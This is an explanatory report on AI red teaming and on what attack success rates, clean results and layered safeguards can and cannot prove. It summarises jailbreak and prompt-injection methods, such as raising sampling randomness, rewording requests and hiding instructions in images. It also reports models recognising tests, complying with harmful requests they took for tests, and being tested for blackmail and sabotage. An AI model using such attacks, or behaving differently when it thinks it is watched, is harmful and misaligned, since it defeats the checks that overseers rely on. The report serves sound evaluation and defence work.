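Entrants filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The judges treated each report as a small scientific paper and sent most of them back at the first stage of review, usually because the entrant had shown another example of a known kind of failure. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so entrants could not hide failed attempts.

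### Developers, outside experts and governments

Most testing before release happens out of public view. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six early exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Some developers recruited experts in fields such as national security, healthcare and law, and in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. The experts sometimes tested a version of the model without safeguards, which lets a tester find out what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do.

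Microsoft has a permanent red team that had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. The team only identifies risks, and the engineers responsible for each product fix them.

In one published red-teaming case, a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, so an attacker could make the server send requests to internal systems by uploading a file, with no clever prompt needed. In another, testers found that a model that could read images was easier to manipulate with harmful instructions placed inside a picture than with typed ones. In a third, a team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam.

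Other cases had no attacker. The testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. They also asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender, to see whether it would draw each as a man or a woman.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from Microsoft's red-teaming work that simple attacks often succeed where researchers might expect an attacker to need advanced mathematics. They also distinguish red teaming, which can look for new harms in a particular product, from benchmarking, which puts the same questions to every model and measures harms already defined. For its Phi-3 models, Microsoft used what it calls a "break-fix" cycle, in which testers attacked the model, developers retrained it, and the testers attacked again. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so they are better evidence of what such a team can find than of how much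 it misses.

Governments also run red-team exercises. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a challenge on cultural and linguistic risks in different regions, because most red teaming had focused on the West, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Britain's AI Security Institute ran a contest with the security company Gray Swan on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Entrants got every model to break every rule in the contest many times.

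Government institutes also test commercial products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined these ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

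### Models that attack models

A developer can also have one language model attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third program judges whether the answer is harmful. In more elaborate versions, the attacker uses the judgement to improve its next attempt. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published an early version in 2022, and the approach spread quickly. Of the 104 research papers that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* surveyed, 42 used AI to help generate or judge prompts, while 20 relied on people alone.

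Automation suits language models because testers need to repeat each prompt many times to learn how often it works. Developers and institutes have published tools for this, including Microsoft's PyRIT and the British institute's Inspect. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the 2024 prize for best single submission describes automated testing as a large advantage.

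Judging the model's answers is often the weak point of an exercise. Early systems used classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text, which recognised only the kinds of offence in those collections. An attacking model could therefore produce thousands of failures without revealing a new kind. McGregor and colleagues write that automated scoring at DEF CON in 2024 "proved more confusing than useful", and they considered a way for people to label answers by hand the most valuable thing the organisers could add.

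Language models have improved a great deal since then, so this experience may be weak evidence about today's automated judges. CSET raises the more lasting objection that a testing framework cannot determine which failures its users should look for. If a bank never thinks to test how its chatbot treats recently bereaved customers, running ten times as many prompts about fraud will not reveal any problems there.

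### Time, people, access and instructions

The early exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggest that testers with little time look for easy successes. Members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, and some kept returning to the same subject because the model readily gave harmful answers there. They may have left harder subjects untested. Experts with several months explored their subjects in more detail, but they also already knew more, so time alone may not explain the difference.

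Testers' backgrounds also affect what they test. Given the same model and the same two days at the 2024 contest, a security engineer concentrated on getting past the filter, while an entrant with experience in policy research tested a specific use that the model's documentation implied. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that in 2023 Carlos Moreno tried to find out how students in his home state of Oklahoma could use chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history, the subject of a new state law. A tester from another country would be unlikely to think of that. In-house teams may be especially likely to miss such uses, since *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of linguistics, history, law and ethics.

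A tester with access only to the finished product cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from a safeguard or from the model's lack of knowledge. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) therefore suggests that developers who want to test their safeguards always include a version of the model without them for comparison. If that version also cannot explain how to make a toxin, the absence of instructions in the finished product's answer is not evidence that the safeguards work.

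The organisers of the 2024 contest discovered only while reading the reports that their system handled flagged requests more permissively than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system passed it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. OLMo did not always follow those instructions. Entrants could not see this process, so some were finding faults in the connection between two programs while believing that they were testing a model.

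Detailed instructions steer testers towards problems the developer already has in mind, while vague ones can leave them exploring failures with little relevance to real use. Payments also steer testers. On the first day of the 2024 exercise, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts alongside a $500 prize for systematic flaws. Entrants submitted many jailbreaks in response, and by evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for them.

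The change frustrated the security engineer, but he went on to produce broader demonstrations. He won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. This is some of the better evidence that incentives affect findings, because the person and the model stayed the same. However, the evidence comes from only one person, who had also had a day's practice and several conversations with the judges.

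### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that red teaming comes close to this when companies and governments offer it as an answer to every risk without defining it. All six early exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Examples of the behaviour became public in only three cases. Developers often gave too little detail about their fixes for outsiders to judge whether they had worked.

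Employees may hesitate to recommend that their company cancel a product, and outside testers who recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. If a law required red teaming without specifying how to do it, a company could comply by having someone try casual prompts for an afternoon.

As a remedy, the paper proposes a list of questions for developers to answer. Before an exercise, the developer should state which version of the model it will test, which threats it will test for, and how much risk it would accept. The record of the exercise should cover the testers' expertise, time, tools and access. Afterwards, the developer should explain who will see the results, what the exercise cost, who must fix the problems, and how the fixes will be checked.

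Developers have a good reply to part of this criticism. The paper acknowledges that in all six cases, red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Releasing a model after repairing it can be the right decision, and publishing successful attacks can help people copy them. These points support red teaming as a way to find flaws, but they do not give the public a reason to feel reassured by an exercise whose scope and results remain secret. A developer could publish the cost, the testers' hours and the main risks it left untested without revealing any harmful prompts.

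### One profession or several

Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari, who helped write that critique, also worked on the paper by Sinha and colleagues, which proposes a more ambitious remedy. It would make AI red teaming a branch of conventional security testing, which already has rules of engagement, reporting procedures and legal protections for testers. Security testing also has well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas many AI tools are research code that nobody maintains. Security testers have adapted to new technology before, including the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices.

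Sinha and colleagues also argue that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and the exercises support this. A team that tested only a model's answers could easily have missed the flaw in Microsoft's video application, the link between OLMo and its filter, and the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent.

Opponents reply that the work requires different skills. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming* lists linguistics, psychology and data science among them, and notes that a model's behaviour can cause safety failures without a flaw in the code. Some also fear that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. CSET takes a middle position. It considers both writing prompts and breaking into networks important, but says they need different expertise and test environments, and that neither can substitute for the other.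 This is a strong argument against having network engineers do all the work, but a weaker one against the mixed team that Sinha and colleagues propose.

The case for a separate approach is stronger for social harms. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report that calls for public involvement and attention to inequalities of power. When a chatbot gives a biased answer to a polite question, there is no adversary to imitate, and the people affected may be the first to notice. They also have a stake in deciding what counts as harm. The judges in 2024 had to consider that some depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. A security team that hired a psychologist or a sociologist would know more about such a question but would have no more authority to settle it.

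Supporters of the security approach can answer that public participation without a method produces a collection of anecdotes. In 2024 most entrants at first submitted isolated failures, and several produced good reports only after the judges taught them to gather systematic evidence. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also questions how much priority researchers give to disputed harms. Of the 104 papers it covers, 69 dealt only with risks people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks it considers unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. It warns that too much attention to the first group can make models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

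One exercise on the bank's chatbot could include network testers, skilled prompt writers and customers who speak the languages the bank serves, all working under the same rules. That would address most of the practical objections on each side. It would not settle which harms deserve the limited time, because the bank and its red team write the rules of engagement, and customers have a say only if the bank invites them.

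## What attack results prove

After a red-team exercise, the bank receives a collection of conversations and usually a percentage, the attack success rate. Developers cite this rate as evidence that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers cite it as evidence that one jailbreak works better than another. How well it supports either claim depends on how the team counted. A rate of zero needs the most care, because the model may be safe, or the team may have tested too little or tested the wrong things.

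### What the rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed under a stated procedure. Testers choose a set of goals, such as 200 forbidden requests, and decide how many attempts to make at each. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, labels each answer a success or a failure. The testers then divide either the number of successful attempts by all attempts, or the number of goals achieved at least once by all goals.

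Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the success rate of prompt injection attacks both per attempt and per scenario. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the model, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 9.26 per cent of all attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78 per cent).

The choice of figure also affects comparisons between models. The same attacker succeeded against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, in 2.68 per cent of attempts and in 27 scenarios. Its success rate per attempt was less than a third of its rate against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded in only slightly fewer scenarios.

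### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose that each attempt at a goal has the same chance p of success and that no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is nearly 10 per cent in ten attempts, 63 per cent in 100, and more than 99 per cent in 500. Two laboratories could therefore correctly publish different rates for the same attack on the same model, with one reporting 1 per cent per attempt and the other 63 per cent over 100 attempts.

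Readers cannot use this formula to convert one published average into the other, because some goals are harder than others. If every attempt on Claude Fable 5.1 had a 9.26 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have broken them all, but the attacks failed on nine. In an extreme case, an attack would always work on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest. Its average would be 1 per cent per attempt, and after a thousand attempts at each goal it would still have achieved only 1 per cent of the goals. Readers need the number of successes for each goal to tell such a case from one where all goals are equally hard.

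Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who wants dangerous advice from a chatbot can ask a hundred times with little effort, so the chance of at least one success is closer to the real risk. An attacker who plants instructions in a company's documents may get only a few tries because, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts make detection more likely.

### Comparing two rates

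Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be similar enough to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

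Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks and reported success rates of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for a rival. Their method varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. They collected eight answers to each request at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring program chose the most harmful one for the judge. The rival method adds a computed string of characters to the request, and they collected only one answer per request for it. With 392 attempts, a request that has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt will succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

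Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two of Meta's Llama 2 models. A single answer succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at almost every randomness setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness. Greater randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that previously had almost none, and many of those requests then succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

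They also sent 160 requests to one Llama 2 model 50 times each, using high randomness but no jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, the best reached 88 per cent on the same model with about as many attempts, and most stayed below 60 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes an elaborate jailbreak should first show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

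The 160 requests written by Chu and colleagues illustrate a failure of measurement validity, because some of them were not clearly forbidden. One, meant to be harmful, asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Another ten concerned political activities that OpenAI's usage policy restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80 per cent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would be alarming only if the requests were really forbidden.

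Comparisons between kinds of harm can also mislead. A model may seem more willing to help with hate speech than with crime only because the testers wrote easier requests about hate speech. If both sets of requests come from real use, the comparison shows which kind of harmful answer the model gives more often in practice.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to extend the threat model before they start, so that it states what counts as a successful attack, what population of goals the requests represent, and what the attacker knows and may do. They accept that much red teaming doesn't need this, because it only looks for examples of failure and doesn't try to measure anything.

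### Mistakes by the judge

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, a judge's mistakes can make two equally safe models look different. Let a be the true success rate for single attempts, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is:

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two models whose true rate of harmful answers is 50 per cent, and a judge that classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76 per cent of the harmful answers and 16 per cent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. For the second, it flags 90 per cent of the harmful answers and 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The second model looks much less safe, although only the judge's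 mistakes differ.

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored their jailbreak with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and the judge catches every success but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then about 1.1 per cent, and about ten out of eleven apparent successes are false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers measure the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each jailbreak. If the accuracy differs much between them, statistical methods can correct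 the measured success rates.

### When every attack fails

Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts on the bank's chatbot and none succeeds. The true success rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 1,000 attempts to miss. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

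Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent attempts all fail, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. The 95 per cent is how often the method would give a correct limit over many repeated tests, not the chance that this particular model is below the limit, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

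For 1,000 attempts the limit is 0.3 per cent. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, and their requests are like those in the test, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the team would need 30 million attempts without a success.

The number of failures this limit allows depends heavily on whether requests in use are like those in the test. A red team sends mostly forbidden requests, while most customers ask about their accounts. If only one request in 10,000 is forbidden, ten million uses a day include 1,000 forbidden requests, and the same limit allows three failures.

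The rule gives much less assurance against an adversary who searches for a weakness. Suppose one wording in a million defeats the chatbot. A thousand random wordings will almost certainly miss it, and the team will correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3 per cent of wordings work. But an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and share it with others, so attackers' success rate no longer depends on the share of wordings that work.

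Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest how much success rates can differ between a fixed set of attacks and an attacker that has practised. Gray Swan tested the model with a fixed set of attacks that had worked on other models in public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0 per cent chance with 15. An automated attacker broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios after practising on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models. It also had 200 attempts at each, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately generous to the attacker, but warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

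### How much a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three sets a limit, but a company about to release a model also wants to know how much a clean result should increase its confidence that the model is safe. Kaur (2026) calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and argues that safety tests are informative and that developers should calculate in advance which claims a test can support.

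Kaur sets three conditions for predicting a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in a test. Statistical sufficiency means the sample is large enough. Distributional validity means the test requests represent those the model will receive in use. Structural generalisation means the model also behaves well when requests are worded differently from those in the test.

To calculate statistical sufficiency, Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, for example that it is 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent. Kaur says that halving is the improvement safety reports claim most often. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with the higher rate would get through all 520 without a failure 59 per cent of the time, and a model with the lower rate would do so 77 per cent of the time. Dividing 59 by 77 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.77, and a clean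 result should multiply the odds of the higher rate by that factor. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50 to 44 per cent.

If the two possible rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, the same clean result is strong evidence for the lower one. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is about 0.07, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 per cent.

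In general, let p be the higher rate and r × p the lower one. To multiply the odds of the higher rate by a factor τ, where τ is less than 1, the number of clean prompts needed is about:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

A developer can also start from the largest number of prompts it can afford, N, and calculate the lowest harm rate for which a clean result would have the required effect:

p ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

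Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. A clean result on that many prompts can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

| What a clean result would establish | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
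| The odds of this rate, against half of it, fall by half | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is unsafe should fall before release depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who considers it 100 times worse, and who starts from even odds, should require the odds to fall a hundredfold.

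Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure in a test of 520 prompts, where the claim is that the failure rate has halved. The clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure if the higher rate is above about 0.13 per cent, and weaker if it is below that. At a rate of 1 per cent, for example, the less safe model would produce about five failures, so even a single failure would count in favour of the safer model.

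The same reasoning applies to skilled red teams. Suppose a campaign by experts would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1 per cent example. But if the experts would also break the acceptably safe one 85 per cent of the time, their failure reduces the odds by only a third. An attack method is therefore a good test only if it succeeds often against unsafe models and much less often against safe ones.

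Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the 90 per cent, a laboratory would have to run the campaign on a model it knew was unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them. Laboratories must also count a whole campaign as one trial, because experts choose each prompt based on the model's last answer.

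### Current tests and what more data would fix

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used test collections, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. If a developer halved a harm rate of 1 per cent, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 15 per cent with the smallest collection to 59 per cent with the largest. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Setting a limit on one model's harm rate takes fewer prompts. Seven of the eight collections have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1 per cent, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1 per cent.

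The harm rates in this audit are assumptions, and the eight collections measure different things. The smallest mainly tests whether models refuse harmless requests, while the largest consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore better evidence about what tests of this size can do than about which collection is best.

Collections of test prompts are effectively smaller than they look, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. If n prompts come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts in AdvBench would give as much information as about 274 independent prompts.

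Kaur also compared AdvBench and another collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Most of those users were not attackers, so this does not show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing tests.

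More prompts of the same kind improve statistical sufficiency, but they don't help with the other two conditions. To improve distributional validity, testers need samples of real requests to the model, from attackers as well as ordinary users. For structural generalisation, they need reworded and translated requests, and types of attack that the developer has not seen.

Developers could supply some of the missing evidence just by reporting their results more fully. In nine documents that developers published about their models, Kaur found only one result with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. Anthropic's document for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five answers to each prompt. A reader therefore cannot tell what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which is the rate users would experience. Kaur wants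 developers to publish such counts with the claim they support, and to state before the test which harm rate they hope to rule out. Under this proposal, independent bodies would keep some test prompts secret and check the design of the tests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean result contains more information than the rule of three uses, because some requests come closer to producing a harmful answer than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a request comes by its elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A request that the model refuses ten times out of ten may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

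Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous requests in a sample to forecast how dangerous the worst request would be in a larger one. A larger sample will probably include worse requests, and they found that the increase often follows a regular pattern. They convert each request's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. The points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to the number of requests expected in use. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line.

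In an invented example, the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of about one in a million (10^−6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of about one in 10,000 (10^−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 would have a probability of about one in 470, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could therefore foresee a serious failure without having seen any harmful answers.

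Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

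To save computing time, the team mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text. This understates the risk, because a chatbot can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75 per cent of these tests, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

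The forecasts depend on ten measurements, and nobody has checked them at the scale of a popular chatbot. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test. The method also assumes that requests after deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Like the rule of three, the forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't account for attackers who adapt to the model.

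Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one particular text. They first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

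Mistakes by the judge, which is another language model, could explain part of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests. But it flagged answers to only 18 per cent of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can explain most of Llama's 74 per cent only if the judge wrongly flagged Llama's answers much more often.

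Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If a particular harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. In their tests, this gave about the same estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also warns that the estimates can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce.

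The team then had a language model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of a question about spreading hostility towards foreigners raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent. An attacker could find such a wording by trying a couple of dozen paraphrases. This is strong evidence against judging a model by one version of each request.

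### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that can recognise tests might behave differently. It could refuse a harmful request because it has learned that testers reward refusal, or carry out a harmful action because it classifies the situation as a simulation.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked each model which was which. In random pairs of one test and one record of real use, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The real conversations came from public sources and may not be typical. A model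 that can recognise a test when asked also might not consider the question unprompted.

Developers more often count how many times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation with a user who had become emotionally dependent on the model, nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool's output described the model as treating the conversation as a graded exercise. The model behaved well in that conversation. In other cases, it apparently took the situation for a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

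Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But this difference may arise because the model suspects a test more often when the danger is obvious, and obvious dangers are easier to avoid.

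Experiments that change the model's beliefs avoid this problem. When Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly in an experiment by Schoen and colleagues, but that Knecht and colleagues found little effect in openly available models. In June 2026 Anthropic described the effects in Claude Sonnet 5 as modest so far, although the model mentioned tests much more often than its predecessors.

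Clean results are weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100 of 1,000 clean tests then carry any information about its behaviour in use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If the model recognises every test, running more tests of the same kind adds no information about its behaviour in use.

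Some testers have responded by declining to draw conclusions. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail and murder. The model had often remarked on being tested, the company explained, and it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model for a similar reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

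Some evaluators state the limits of their results when they publish them. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found no case of it. The institute called this encouraging but added that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

### Found and unfound flaws

One confirmed successful attack proves that a flaw exists under the conditions of the test. Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence as a change in odds. If a procedure wrongly reports a harmful answer one time in 100, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce such an answer by 100. Finding no harmful answer barely changes those odds when the behaviour is rare, because a model that could produce one would probably pass too.

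A successful attack shows only that the attack worked on a particular version of the model, with particular settings and a particular kind of access. If the testers switched off the filters, they have not shown that a customer could get the same answer. One success also does not show how often the attack works or how much harm it would do.

No number of failed attacks proves that a model has no flaws. A million failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of three in a million, and they don't cover methods that nobody tried. The same was true of the tiger teams of the 1970s. Karger and Schell's solution was a component small enough to prove correct, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

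## Layered safeguards and the cost of attack

Nobody can prove that a language model will refuse every dangerous request, so developers use several safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. Security engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares it to designing a plane to land safely after losing an engine. The approach works well when the safeguards fail for different reasons, but much less well when a single attack can defeat them all.

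### One request, several safeguards

Suppose a model can write and run code, and a user asks it to break into a company's server. The first safeguard can apply before the model reads the request. The developer can check who holds the account and reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such limits for Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and it made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

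An input classifier then reads the request. This program, often a language model itself, sorts requests into allowed and forbidden. If it lets the request through, the main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline forbidden ones. OpenAI tested this layer with jailbreaks that sought help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent.

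If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can cut it off partway. The model may also try to act, for example by sending a command to the server, so the developer can limit which tools it may use and which computers it can reach. OpenAI also runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop any that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review the action, but in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

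Every safeguard also stops some legitimate work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks and even work with no obvious connection to hacking. Each layer a developer adds can block more legitimate work. If three classifiers each wrongly block a different 1 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 3 per cent.

### When layers fail together

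Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the next, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that 2 per cent of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks in total, so testing each layer alone would give the same results. But at least 2 per cent of attacks now get through all three layers, which is at least 20 times as many as before.

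Improving one layer also achieves much less when the layers share a weakness. If failures are independent, halving one layer's misses cuts the share of attacks that get past every layer from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. If 2 per cent of attacks can get through all the layers in the same way, the share stays above 2 per cent unless the improvement happens to address that shared weakness.

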